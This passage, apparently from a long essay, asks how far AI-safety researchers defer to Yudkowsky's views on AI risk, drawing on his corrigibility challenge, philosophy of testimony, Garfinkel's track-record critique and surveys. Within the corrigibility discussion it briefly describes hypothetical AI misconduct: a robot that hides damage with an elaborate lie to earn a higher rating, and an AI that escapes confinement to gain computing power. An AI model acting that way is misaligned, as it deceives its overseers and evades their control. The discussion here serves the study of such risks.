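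More than a dozen people answered. Most of those who gave a time had spent between half an hour and three hours. One was a self-described total amateur, another had never done any research on the subject, and a third used an OpenAI text generator to help. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, wrote a list of fifteen items that one reader called the best so far. According to *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled*, a longer explanation that another reader wrote in 2023, Kulveit had answered in Yudkowsky's frame rather than his usual one.

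Kulveit's first item gives an idea of the level. He proposed to penalise the AI for any strong statistical connection between its own state and distant parts of the world. If it started mining an asteroid, for instance, someone who knew the AI's state could predict a lot about the asteroid, and the penalty would rise. He also suggested penalising every bit of computation and deducting points if the AI disturbed hidden tripwires.

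Yudkowsky's own list has sixteen principles. A reader later reposted it separately as *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, which makes it easy to compare with the entries:

| Yudkowsky's principle | Closest idea among the entries |
|---|---|
| Look for adequate solutions, never the best one | Ask for a solution at the 90th percentile instead of the top |
| Think in concepts close to the operators' own | Reason in terms that people can read |
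| Don't model other minds in detail | Don't simulate other intelligences beyond what the task needs |
| Learn only what the task requires | A system for proving theorems shouldn't be able to learn to predict people |
| Understand correction well enough to supply what the designers forgot | Stop and tell the operators about any way to make the system easier to correct |
| Stay far from any design that would do the opposite of what people want | Nothing close |
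| Have no conscious experience | Nothing close |

Most of his other principles also have at least a rough counterpart in the thread. Some of that overlap means very little, because he named four ideas himself when he set the challenge, including low impact and the ability to shut the system down.

The principle about opposites is a good example of what Yudkowsky thinks others miss. An AI with a perfect description of everything people value would also have a perfect description of what they would hate most. A single error that reversed a sign could make the AI pursue that, and somebody could blackmail it by threatening to bring it about. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the description out of a system that people had to build in a hurry. He asked what would happen if the most attractive part of the design went wrong, which nobody else in the thread seems to have done.

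The entries also contain ideas missing from his list. One person suggested measuring an AI's impact by how hard it would be to undo, compared with a world in which the AI had done nothing. Another wanted the system to fail early, loudly and with a full explanation, so that its designers would become less confused over time.

The weakest part was the judging of the results. The praise for Kulveit's list probably came from Yudkowsky. One participant hoped he and Christiano would grade the entries, but the thread has no grades from either and no verdict on whether anybody matched Yudkowsky's list.

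The replies to the entries may be better evidence than the entries. Kulveit's entry, the favourite, proposed an AI whose final goal is to stop existing, so that finishing its task would be the simplest way to reach that goal. An ordinary commenter objected that a strong AI might prefer to destroy the world so that nobody could ever rebuild the AI. The ability to notice such problems is supposed to be rare.

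In a longer exchange, one participant wanted to treat the AI as an engineering hazard. The design used special hardware, at least three identical processors that had to agree, and small explosive charges to cut the power. The AI would act like a contractor, proposing plans that people could reject. Another participant answered that a human contractor is safe *while planning*, but an AI might not be. Escaping would give it more computing power and more to read, which would help it plan better, so it would have a reason to escape before submitting anything. The engineer had thought of many failures and assumed the system would be hostile, but had not noticed that the contractor comparison relied on the comforting assumption that planning is safe. Coral would probably call the engineer's caution ordinary paranoia. The exchange fits the idea that intelligent, worried people stop partway, though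 the person who spotted the assumption had no trouble explaining it.

### Christiano's dissent and the limits of the challenge

Christiano took part but thought the challenge was mistaken. He didn't see what anyone would do with a long list of features such as "shuts down when asked". He wanted to know what would cause a system to have them, and gave an example answer.

Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a valuable vase. It can tell the owner, clean up and say nothing, try feebly to hide the damage, or buy an identical vase and invent an elaborate lie. The owner would like each of these less than the one before, but gives the elaborate lie the best rating because they never discover it. Christiano concluded that there are two separate ways to get a high rating, keeping people informed and fooling them completely, and that the behaviour in between is rated badly.

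He thought this made corrigibility a fairly natural category, which a system might learn without a separate rule for every case. He didn't claim to know how to keep a system on the right side of the gap. The comment hardly qualified as an entry under Yudkowsky's instructions, but one reader said it gave them a better sense of why corrigibility might be natural than anything else they had read.

Christiano's prediction that the result would depend mostly on taste therefore looks right. He and Yudkowsky disagree about what a useful contribution would look like, so a contest judged by Yudkowsky would mostly measure how closely people share his taste. Kulveit did well after adopting Yudkowsky's frame, which is at least consistent with this.

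The challenge has limits besides the entrants' familiarity with Yudkowsky's earlier work. He told them in the instructions what to think about, so nobody was working unprompted, and he gave them very little time. One commenter remarked that the people who could do this well tend to be busy. The entrants were self-selected, and some were plainly not trying to win.

A better test would show people a new and plausible plan for making an AI safe, and have judges count the serious flaws each person found. The judges wouldn't know whose answers they were reading, and at least some of them would disagree with Yudkowsky. The test would still only measure whether people notice flaws when asked to look for them, but its results would be hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

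### Arguments that may be unfinished

Some entrants weren't sure what the challenge required. The person who wanted systems to fail loudly wrote a long and careful list, then said they didn't know what Yudkowsky usually means by "corrigibility", or whether he means one coherent thing. Another couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky wanted a description of how the AI should behave or advice for the engineers.

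These people may have missed something that is clear to Yudkowsky. A less flattering explanation for him is that the arguments are unclear or incomplete. Nobody can rebuild an argument from premises that were never written down, so a reader who tries and fails may have found a gap in the argument.

Christiano holds a view of this kind, as his reply to the List made clear. He thinks that many of Yudkowsky's claims about how AI systems will behave outside their training are roughly right, but that the reasoning is too sloppy to support a conclusion several steps away. If each of five steps is only roughly right, the errors can add up to a large one. He would like to see a real discussion of these claims and thinks Yudkowsky would be a good person to push it forward. He has also called for somebody to write the arguments out properly. Both men are in effect complaining that this should have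 been done already, though Yudkowsky thinks he has finally done it and Christiano thinks nobody has.

Yudkowsky has a possible defence in the dialogues, where Coral describes security mindset as "not entirely effable", meaning that nobody can fully put it into words. That may be true of many skills, but it would be a poor defence of an argument, because critics can't examine what nobody can state, and readers who lack the skill would have to trust those who claim to have it. The more the case depends on what can't be stated, the stronger the charge of deference becomes.

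If an argument is complete but hard to find, able people who disagree about other things should mostly accept it once they see it. If it is incomplete, they should fill its gaps in different ways and reach different conclusions. Responses to the List show both patterns. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that systems with many different motives could do well in training, and the DeepMind team largely accepted some of the List's points but split on others. So some of the List seems to be hard to come up with but reasonably finished, while other parts may still be incomplete.

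### The version for everybody

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and *The Problem* are both written for general readers, which looks inconsistent with the complaints. If almost nobody in the field could have produced the arguments, it seems odd to expect people outside it to judge them.

Many ideas are easy to follow but hard to come up with, so an argument can consistently be both. Most people can see within a minute why a computer should store a hash instead of a password, but few would have thought of it, and many clever programmers would have encrypted the password file instead. A general reader can also follow the five steps about training.

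But the simple version may not be quite the same argument. The MIRI researcher Max Harms gave a short version in an interview with Wilbin. He said that nobody knows which goal to give an AI, because philosophers have failed for thousands of years to settle what it means to be good, and that with machine learning, people have very little ability to understand what is driving the system anyway. The public case also includes the claim that a system much more capable than people, with goals they didn't intend, would have reasons to take resources people need and would be able to take them.

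A reader can weigh all of this without special training, and may reasonably conclude that building such a system would be very dangerous. But the List also claims that the available methods will almost certainly fail, that nobody is on course to find better ones in time, and that the obvious fixes don't work. Most of its technical points are meant to rule out ways catastrophe might be avoided. Without them, a reader has good reason to worry but not much reason to put the chance of catastrophe at 99% rather than 20%.

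MIRI itself may have acknowledged something like this. Raemon (2025), in *Why Corrigibility is Hard, and Important [IABED Resources]*, recalls a MIRI passage about its attempts to design a corrigible AI. MIRI had brought in some very able people, and had talked to others who thought specifying such a mind in a toy setting was obviously not that hard. As Raemon remembers it, MIRI wrote that the technical intuitions it gained from this work were the real reason for its particularly strong confidence. Raemon was paraphrasing from memory, so the original wording may have been more guarded.

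If the paraphrase is fair, the public can examine the simple argument, but the extra confidence comes from an experience that very few people have had. Christiano doesn't think the experience justifies that confidence. He writes that MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility is "not much evidence" that corrigibility is unworkable, because society has put very little effort into the problem, and MIRI would probably also fail at most problems that established fields solve routinely. A reader of the book who hasn't worked on corrigibility can't settle that disagreement from the simple argument. Someone who follows the argument as far as "this is very dangerous", and then adopts Yudkowsky's near-certainty because he seems to know, has assessed the danger independently but taken the near-certainty on trust.

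## Deference and how much a borrowed belief counts

Almost everyone takes some parts of a view on trust and works out other parts alone, so it makes sense to ask about deference one belief at a time. Suppose Yudkowsky announced, without explanation, that he now put the chance of AI catastrophe at 5%. People who hold their estimate because he holds it would lower it to match, while those who don't defer to him might be shaken but would want to know why he had changed his mind.

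Someone who defers completely to an adviser still uses their own information. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) describes complete deference roughly as believing what you expect the adviser would believe if they also had your extra evidence. For example, a patient who defers completely to a doctor still has to mention an allergy the doctor doesn't know about.

Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, gives an example of influence without deference. An expert called Jill explains her reasoning to another, Iris, who makes up her own mind by examining it critically before accepting the conclusion.

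People can also start out deferring and later stop. Someone who believed Yudkowsky at nineteen because he seemed brilliant, then worked through the arguments at twenty-five, no longer defers on them, provided they could have ended up disagreeing. Someone who would have found a reason to agree whatever the arguments were like hasn't really checked them.

Letting someone else choose the questions is harder to classify. *Tools for deferring gracefully*, an essay on how to rely on other people's judgement, distinguishes between deferring about facts, about what is important, and about concepts and questions. A researcher might spend years studying whether AI systems will resist being switched off, because Yudkowsky said it was a central question. The researcher could still reach an answer entirely independently. But borrowing the question can tilt a person's overall estimate, since someone who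 only studies how things might go wrong will know many more reasons for pessimism than for optimism.

According to the same essay, a person may be deferring without realising it if they associate an idea directly with a particular person, can't easily think of the evidence or of what would change their mind, or feel nervous about saying the opposite. None of these signs is proof. Many people, for example, forget the evidence for things they once checked carefully.

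### The guru and his followers

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count how many people hold each view. His difficult case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. If a thousand of them agree with him, does the layperson learn anything beyond the fact that the guru holds the view?

Goldman answers with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false, and multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. Write H for the claim, X for the guru's believing it and Y for a follower's believing it. The bar in P(X | H) means "given", so this is the probability that the guru believes the claim given that it is true. The ratio for both beliefs together splits into two parts:

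P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The part in the first brackets is the guru's own ratio, and the rest is what the follower adds. If the follower believes whatever the guru believes, whether or not it is true, the top and bottom of the second fraction are both 1. The follower's ratio is therefore 1, and multiplying by it leaves the guru's ratio unchanged.

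Suppose a source would believe a claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 4. A listener who gave the claim a 20% chance, or odds of one to four, should raise that to 50% on learning that the source believes it. If ten people who merely copied the source then say they believe it too, the ratio is still 4 and the listener should stay at 50%. If the listener mistook all eleven for independent judges with a ratio of 4 each, the combined ratio would be over four million, and the listener would be practically certain on the evidence of one person.

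Suppose one more person hears the source's case and partly checks it. This person agrees with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false, so their agreement has a ratio of 2. It raises the total from 4 to 8 and the listener's estimate to about 67%. The agreement counts because the check could have led them to disagree, which would have lowered the total from 4 to about 1.3.

A follower's agreement adds no evidence beyond the source's own opinion if the follower is just as likely to agree when the source is wrong as when the source is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". This holds whether they follow the source 80% of the time or only 40%.

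Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes Dawn, who answers a logic problem by looking at the answers of three reliable friends and adopting the most popular. She may well be more accurate than any of them, and nobody could predict her answer from one friend's alone. But anyone who has already seen all three answers learns nothing from hers. Similarly, someone who averages several prominent thinkers' published estimates of AI risk will probably end up with a number that none of them gave. It would look like an independent opinion and might be quite sensible, but it would contain no new evidence.

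Goldman describes two ways a second believer can add evidence. They might reach the belief independently of the source, as a second eyewitness does. Or they might listen to the source's reasons, think of objections the source never considered, and find that the objections fail. People who first met the arguments for catastrophe in Yudkowsky's writing can't add evidence in the first way, at least for those arguments, but they can in the second.

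### Choosing whom to follow

*When experts disagree* (Coady 2007) objects that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that his proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* (Alves and Posselt) explains the objection with a weather forecaster. Suppose several sensible people believe her forecast only because she made it, but trust her because they know her record. They may be bad at predicting the weather and still be good judges of forecasters, so a newcomer who knows nothing about her learns something from their trust.

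In *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's later book, Alexandra (2014) accepts the argument and applies it to climate change. Even if most climate scientists had taken their view from a few colleagues, they are well placed to know which colleagues are competent, so their choice of whom to trust is still a reason to accept that view. Alexandra rejects Coady's similar defence of rumours, though. Coady thinks people filter out implausible rumours as they pass them on, so wide circulation usually counts in a rumour's favour. Alexandra objects that people who share a false belief will find rumours that fit it plausible, and so will pass on the wrong ones.

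In 2013 the philosopher Jennifer Lackey made a related objection, which Barnett sets out and answers. In his version, a student called Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. Chad might be willing to copy anything, or he might rely on Beth more responsibly, considering how reliable she is, watching for signs that she has gone wrong, and comparing her answer with what he already knows. Lackey thinks in the second case his agreement carries some weight of its own, even if his belief rests completely on hers.

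Barnett agrees that there is new evidence here but says it comes from Chad's good opinion of Beth, not from his copying. If Chad had judged her reliable, then fallen ill and missed the exam, an outsider would have the same extra reason to trust her answer. That seems right, and it limits how much followers like Chad can add to the evidence.

Suppose the outsider thinks Beth is equally likely to be a good source, with a ratio of 4, or a worthless one, with a ratio of 1 because she says yes half the time whatever the truth. Her answer then has a ratio of about 1.9. If Chad would trust a good source 90% of the time and a worthless one 10% of the time, learning that he trusts Beth raises the ratio of her answer to about 3.3. A second judge like Chad, working separately, would raise it to about 3.9. More such judges could not raise it past 4, because their trust is only evidence that Beth is a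 good source. If the outsider already knew that, their trust would add nothing, and Goldman's result would hold again.

People who follow a pessimist because they have looked at his record are stronger evidence than people who follow him because their friends do, but their agreement doesn't make him more reliable. *Tools for deferring gracefully* recommends saying openly which part of an opinion is one's own. For example, instead of saying that AI alignment is hard, someone might say that they haven't tried it themselves, but that all the experts whose writing on AI makes sense to them say it is hard. Their own contribution is the judgement about which writing makes sense, and a listener can give that some weight without mistaking it for a separate opinion on alignment.

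### Many people checking one argument

Most people who have studied the case for AI catastrophe probably fall between Goldman's unthinking followers and his eyewitnesses, who don't talk to each other. They read the same few documents, examined the reasoning and found it good. They aren't deferring, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had come up with the argument independently.

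One danger is that they have seen only one side. Twelve jurors who hear only the prosecution may all reason carefully and still all convict an innocent person, because they can notice a contradiction in the prosecutor's case but not an alibi that nobody mentions.

Agreement among many people can also count for less because they all use the same method. In another of Barnett's cases, millions of people tell a chicken's sex from its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. One person uses a different, equally reliable method based on head movements. If the millions say that a chicken is male and the one person says that it is female, an observer should consider the two about equally likely. The millions count as one person even if they have never met or copied anybody, because when their method is wrong about a chicken, they are all wrong.

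The earlier numbers can be extended to cover a shared blind spot. Suppose that several people like the partial checker above examine the source's argument, each accepting it with probability 0.8 if the conclusion is true and 0.4 if it is false. Suppose also that if the conclusion is false, there is one chance in three that the flaw is hidden, meaning that nobody who learned the subject from this source would recognise it. They would then accept the argument with probability 0.8, as if it were sound. Otherwise the flaw is visible and each accepts with probability only 0.2. (One third of 0.8 plus two thirds of 0.2 is 0.4, as before.)

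If ten checkers all accept the argument, it almost certainly has no visible flaw, because ten people would hardly ever all miss one. But they would have been just as likely to accept an argument with a hidden flaw as a sound one. Together they have a ratio of just under 3:

| Who agrees with the source | Total ratio, including the source's 4 |
|---|---|
| Ten copiers | 4 |
| One checker | 8 |
| Three checkers | about 11.6 |
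| Ten checkers | just under 12 |
| One equally reliable person who found the conclusion independently | 16 |

After the first few checkers, each additional one adds little, and even ten thousand couldn't raise the total above 12. One independent discoverer counts for more than all of them. But if the chance of a hidden flaw were one in ten, the ceiling would be 40, and a handful of checkers would count for more than one discoverer. The important question is therefore how likely the argument, if wrong, is to have a flaw its students can't see. The calculation also assumes that we hear from everyone who checked. If people who find the argument weak tend to move on to other work, those who remain will agree whether or not it is sound.

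Checkers with different training could reduce the chance of a hidden flaw. Wright compares ten identical experts who decide separately to checking the same evidence ten times, and thinks experts are more useful as a group when they bring different skills and knowledge. He doesn't think they have to avoid talking to each other. For example, Iris and Jill may each know enough to rule out some of the alternatives to a hypothesis, and they can rule out the rest only by talking.

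People aren't very good at allowing for dependence between sources. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) uses the example of two doctors who give the same diagnosis. The doctors may have used the same test results, had similar training, or told each other what they thought. In experiments, ordinary people fail to notice how much evidence is redundant when sources share it, though they seem to allow better for shared backgrounds. All three kinds of dependence are plausible among people who learned about AI risk from the same essays and discuss it on the same forums. An outsider is most likely to overlook shared evidence, the kind of dependence that reading the List produces.

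### When the argument is enough

In 2007 Yudkowsky proposed that argument screens off authority. Whether a claim is true affects how good the arguments for it are, and those arguments affect what experts believe. An expert's opinion is therefore evidence of how good the arguments are, and a reader who can judge them in full no longer needs that evidence. Someone who has followed the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational learns almost nothing from hearing that a famous mathematician accepts it.

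If Yudkowsky's own rule is right, people who have worked through the List shouldn't trust its conclusions more because he wrote it, or less because they find him arrogant.

An argument is much less help to people who can't judge it. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a layperson has no way of knowing whether it is true, and he expects experts' arguments to be full of such statements. Laypeople also have trouble telling how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. A layperson can follow every sentence about the coffee-fetching machine without knowing whether trained neural networks reason like it. Yudkowsky accepted that nobody can do without authority completely, because a good authority is more likely to know of evidence that the argument leaves out.

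Goldman thinks a layperson can still learn something by watching experts argue. If one expert answers every point and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. He warns that quick, fluent replies are a poor guide, because practised debaters can sound better informed than they are. A layperson who judges experts by how they argue is still deferring, but has a reason for choosing one over the other.

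Some philosophers go further and think that an expert's word should replace the layperson's own reasons. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, traces this view to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski and sets out the main argument for it. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and a layperson 70%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the expert is right about 79% of the time. A layperson with no other information will therefore do best by always following the expert.

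Lackey objects that the rule would make it rational to believe terrible things. A person brought up among white supremacists might sincerely judge that the group's teachings are more reliable than their own thinking. If a pastor said that women are morally inferior to men, someone who took the pastor as a moral authority would have to accept it, against everything they know. Lackey would rather treat experts as advisers. The rule is also least useful where experts disagree, as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Hubinger do, because a layperson has to choose one of them before letting that expert's judgement replace their own.

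### Original thinkers and accurate ones

Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky started a long forum debate in June 2022. During the debate, Garfinkel didn't dispute that Yudkowsky is an unusually innovative thinker. But he didn't think it followed that people should give Yudkowsky's risk estimates more weight than those of other researchers now in the field.

A person can easily have valuable new ideas and still be overconfident in them. Someone who has ten new ideas, is 90% sure of each, and is right about three could contribute more to a field than a cautious colleague who has never had a new idea or made a mistake. Other researchers still shouldn't be 90% confident in that person's next idea.

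Richard Ngo, who disagreed with Garfinkel, thought that most people in the effective altruism movement should give Yudkowsky's views more weight than they did. He argued that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, because there are so many, and that people who develop new ideas should be expected to have mixed records. Researchers with better records, he said, had mostly not made any big claims. He also thought that, in hindsight, people underestimate how much worse others would have been at inventing the arguments for AI risk. This is a milder form of Yudkowsky's own complaint, though Ngo thought Yudkowsky was systematically overconfident and gave Yudkowsky's overall view of the problem perhaps a 15% or 20% chance of being right.

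Garfinkel answered that people also need to know whether the risk is 5% or 99%. Another participant illustrated why with funding for work to prevent pandemics that could cause extinction. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing such a pandemic makes a lasting difference in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is 50%, it makes a lasting difference in half of them, so the work is worth 5,000 times as much.

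Ngo replied that nobody should adopt one number from Yudkowsky without the rest of his outlook. Yudkowsky also seems to think that extra money for AI safety would achieve very little, so a funder who adopted his whole view might not move the money to AI. Ngo would work out what each serious outlook recommends and look for a compromise between them. That is sensible advice for a funder, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give each outlook, and originality alone is a poor guide.

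Point 41 of the List is a claim about originality, and even if it were completely true, it would be no reason to adopt Yudkowsky's 99.5%. People would need some evidence that his probabilities tend to be accurate, and Goldman thinks a record of past success may be the best evidence a layperson can get. For example, only specialists can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can check. If a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to check it, so people have to judge Yudkowsky by his forecasts on nearer-term questions, such as how fast AI would improve, and then guess how much those reveal about his forecast of extinction.

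## How much the safety field is known to defer

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel did what Goldman recommends and examined Yudkowsky's past forecasts. He began the post after reading "Death with Dignity", in which Yudkowsky presented extinction as virtually certain and said that people could at best meet it with dignity. Garfinkel published his post on 19 June 2022, the same day as Christiano's reply to the List.

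Garfinkel thought that a decent number of people were more frightened of AI than they needed to be, and that excessive deference to Yudkowsky and a few other visible thinkers might be an important reason. Some people would defer to Yudkowsky directly, and others to people who had already done so. Garfinkel worried most about newcomers, who may not know how widely opinion in the field varies. He had even come across the idea that Yudkowsky is almost the only person who can think clearly about alignment risk, which is close to what Yudkowsky says about himself in point 41.

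Garfinkel, who works in the field and takes the risk seriously, makes the charge of deference in his post. He put the chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percent, and called that extremely high. But the post contains little evidence for the charge. He mentions some worrying anecdotes without recounting them. Most of the post is about whether people *should* defer to Yudkowsky, and a list of bad forecasts can't show that they do.

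### The track record

Garfinkel chose his examples to show a particular bias, and warned readers that a fuller survey would look better for Yudkowsky:

| Period | What Yudkowsky thought | Garfinkel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and by default cause human extinction | It didn't arrive |
| 2001 | His own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | The team didn't |
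| 2008 | A few programmers with little computing power could build an AI that would abruptly transform the world | Progress has needed huge amounts of computing power and data |
| Early 2010s | The arguments for AI catastrophe were close to decisive | They relied on a very sudden jump in AI ability, which many researchers came to doubt |
| Mid-2010s | Theorems about rational choice strongly support the case for AI risk | Later critics argued that the theorems imply little about real AI systems |

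Yudkowsky was only about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast. Garfinkel thought it was still relevant because it closely resembles Yudkowsky's current forecast. In both, a new technology will soon kill everybody unless a small group prevents it. The 2008 view comes from a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who put more weight on computing power and data. Hanson also made mistakes, such as praising an AI project that now looks like a dead end, and Garfinkel granted that some of Yudkowsky's other views in the debate were more reasonable than Hanson's.

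Some replies defended Yudkowsky's record. One participant argued that between about 2004 and 2014 nobody was more worth listening to about AI risk, though they later made an exception for the philosopher Nick Bostrom. But they also thought Yudkowsky had always been overconfident and that a bunch of people deferred to him too much. They advised accepting his view that "we're probably doomed" but not a 99% chance of it. Ngo, who criticised the post most heavily, also began by saying that a bunch of people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight, although he thought most effective altruists gave them too little.

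Garfinkel and two of his critics agreed that some people were deferring too much. All three knew the field well, but none had counted how many people were doing this, and "a bunch of people" could mean twenty or two thousand.

Another participant suggested Soares as an independent check on Yudkowsky, since Soares had entered the field much later and held much the same view for similar reasons. Someone replied that Soares could hardly have become MIRI's director if he had disagreed. That is a fair reason to discount his agreement, but it doesn't show that he deferred, because an organisation can also choose a leader who reached its view independently. Not everyone at MIRI necessarily shares his estimate, either. Only five MIRI researchers had answered a survey about a year earlier, and two of them gave figures of 96% to 98%.

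### What Garfinkel took back

After several days of argument, Garfinkel posted his reflections in the comments. He conceded that the post did little to support its central thesis about how much weight Yudkowsky's estimates deserve, and said he would now either defend the thesis properly or drop it. He also said he should have explained how he found his examples. He had read old papers and mailing lists, formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and used the cases that came to mind. One reader pointed out that the two clearest misses came from the same very early stage. Garfinkel thought he might remove the example about theorems, because commenters had shown him a more charitable reading of it.

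He kept the claim that deference to Yudkowsky shapes many people's views, and he offered better evidence for it. Yudkowsky's post "Death with Dignity" had caused a big reaction though it contained no significant new arguments. He couldn't imagine a similar post by anyone else having nearly as much effect, so he thought people must have been responding to the fact that Yudkowsky believed it.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders answered that Yudkowsky had written hundreds of thousands of words in the preceding months on why alignment is hard, so readers weren't relying on his word alone. Another participant doubted that many people had read this material, which consisted of very long, badly organised conversations without summaries. The same participant thought people could read all the arguments and still defer to Yudkowsky on how much weight to give them, because of his status, confidence or emotive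 style.

That last possibility is probably the hardest to rule out, since such people would sincerely say the arguments had persuaded them. But a big reaction doesn't have to mean people adopted his estimate. When someone who helped found a field announces that it has failed, people who think he is wrong will also have a lot to say.

### An account from the inside

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *The problem of graceful deference* (2025) is more direct evidence, because he describes his own deference. Around 2016 he was working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. When people asked why, he gave an elaborate answer about how a better theory would show what sorts of agent are possible and which of them would keep their goals as they changed themselves, and how this would help people find ways to set an AI's values. He now wishes he had answered "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been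 working on that", and added that it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics.

He still thinks the elaborate answer was true and useful. So in 2016 he could have explained the reasoning, and would probably have passed a test of whether he understood it, but that reasoning wasn't the main reason for what he did. A critic could say that many people in the field are in the same position without having noticed, and a good explanation from them wouldn't prove otherwise.

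Benson-Tilsen calls the result a "correlated failure". In his view, people who wanted to prevent AI catastrophe put too much effort into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build the technology, and many made this mistake at once because they had taken their priorities from Yudkowsky. He thinks they could have kept deferring, which nobody can avoid completely, as long as they said they were doing it. Newcomers would then have heard that Yudkowsky thought something, rather than that everyone did, and could have checked whether he did.

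Wei Dai, who had been writing about the same problems for many years, didn't accept that so much deference was necessary. He listed several of Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes that he said were obvious at the time and that he had argued against in public. One was aiming to build safe AI first without worrying enough that this would inspire others to join the race. Another was believing that a small team could win the race while also solving the safety problem. Dai thought that anyone about to spend a career on AI risk could have studied these questions and formed a view first.

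Benson-Tilsen replied that each question would take at least a career, and that he couldn't have mastered them all as a kid just starting out. He said he had told dozens of newcomers between about 2016 and 2019 to stop trying so hard to defer. Dai asked what had actually caused the deference, and suggested youth, human nature, and money from an organisation Yudkowsky had founded. Benson-Tilsen agreed that people naturally want to conform to their group, but said that taking the money had made him feel more obliged to think for himself.

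Dai's record supports him to some extent, since he did disagree at the time, but it doesn't show that most beginners could have done the same. Dai also held Yudkowsky largely responsible for the deference, because he wrote so confidently and didn't push back when people deferred to him. But Garfinkel said that Yudkowsky had often expressed concern about excessive deference. They may both be partly right, because readers can easily miss a warning against deference when the same writer treats disagreement as foolish.

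Benson-Tilsen was deferring about which research to do, and none of this is directly about the probability of catastrophe. People can defer to a senior colleague about research after deciding for themselves that the danger is real. The strategy he borrowed was even fairly hopeful, because it assumed that technical research might succeed in time. His account does make it more believable that people in the field also borrow their estimates of doom. Someone who chooses years of work mainly because Yudkowsky does it may well accept Yudkowsky's probabilities too. But that is a guess, and Benson-Tilsen doesn't say that he took his own probability from Yudkowsky.

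### Who people say they follow

Benson-Tilsen's second complaint was about forecasts of when AGI will arrive. The people directing most of the field's money and effort now assume that it will take less than ten years, and he thinks this apparent consensus is somewhat overconfident and partly unreal. Clarke had made the same complaint in 2022, in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*. Clarke suspected that only a small fraction of those who quote a date had worked it out for themselves, and that people might be treating each other's dates as independent opinions when all of them came from the same ten people or so. Clarke thought discussions of p(doom) might have the same problem.

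A commenter, Evan Gaensbauer, described a similar case. In 2018 more than a dozen people told him that AI would soon reach a certain milestone, and when he asked why, they said that a lot of smart people they trusted were saying so. He spoke to a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from others like them and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. About a year later, Hassabis turned out to be right. The people who told Gaensbauer had picked a good source, but they would have sounded just as confident if Hassabis had been wrong.

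Clarke then ran a survey with a colleague, McCaffary, which 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered in October 2022 (Clarke 2023, *Deference on AI timelines*). Respondents were asked whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most about when advanced AI would arrive. They could name themselves if they relied on their own impression.

The two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy who had written a long report on the question. Each came up at least twice as often as anybody else. The next most common were Yudkowsky, Christiano, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, and Holden Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra. Everyone else was named much less often. The ranking hardly changed when Clarke and McCaffary gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third.

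Yudkowsky was level with Christiano and well behind Cotra. He would probably have come higher if he dominated the field's opinions, but the question was only about dates, and he is better known for saying that AI will kill everyone than for saying when. A person who took a date from Cotra and a probability of doom from Yudkowsky would appear in this survey as deferring only to Cotra.

The answers also depend on how well respondents know themselves. Clarke and McCaffary let each respondent decide how much thought turns a borrowed view into an independent one. As one reader pointed out, claiming an independent view is flattering, and people may do it even in an anonymous survey to avoid admitting to themselves that they don't have one. Another reader said that even when they thought they had their own view on dates, Cotra's and Kokotajlo's numbers had influenced them. The people at the top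 of the ranking may also be deferring to one another. Since anyone could answer, the 91 respondents probably aren't typical even of the two forums' users.

### Borrowed beliefs about the danger itself

Direct admissions of deferring to others about the danger are harder to find, but some exist. Under Clarke's first post, a commenter called Emrik recalled reading Yudkowsky's essays in 2014 and 2015. Emrik wrote that the argument about unfriendly AI had seemed to make sense, but "I was mostly deferring to Eliezer on it", having noticed how much smarter he was about such things.

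Emrik also described how people can defer without anybody noticing. Someone gives technical reasons for thinking that AI is a certain number of years away. Listeners believe they are weighing the reasons but are really using them as an excuse to accept the speaker's number. Clarke admitted to having done something like this many times. Listeners often haven't heard the other side's reasons either.

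Somebody at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, described a more careful kind of deference. They said they partly "defer at a discount" to people who know a great deal about AI and give high estimates. They find these people's arguments pretty persuasive and arrive at a fairly high probability, then lower it to about 5% because they worry that social pressure and selection have distorted expert opinion. They added that if many people do this, the experts have a reason to exaggerate, so that everyone else ends up nearer the right number after the discount. Another participant thought people often said 5% just to mean that they couldn't rule something out.

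This is close to the subtler version of the charge, that people adopt others' alarm but slightly lower the probability of catastrophe. But this person had weighed the arguments, and the deference and the discount moved their estimate in opposite directions. It isn't clear whether the deference left them more worried than they would otherwise have been.

These accounts come from two people who were unusually interested in how they form beliefs. Others may defer more and be less aware of it.

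### Familiarity and concern

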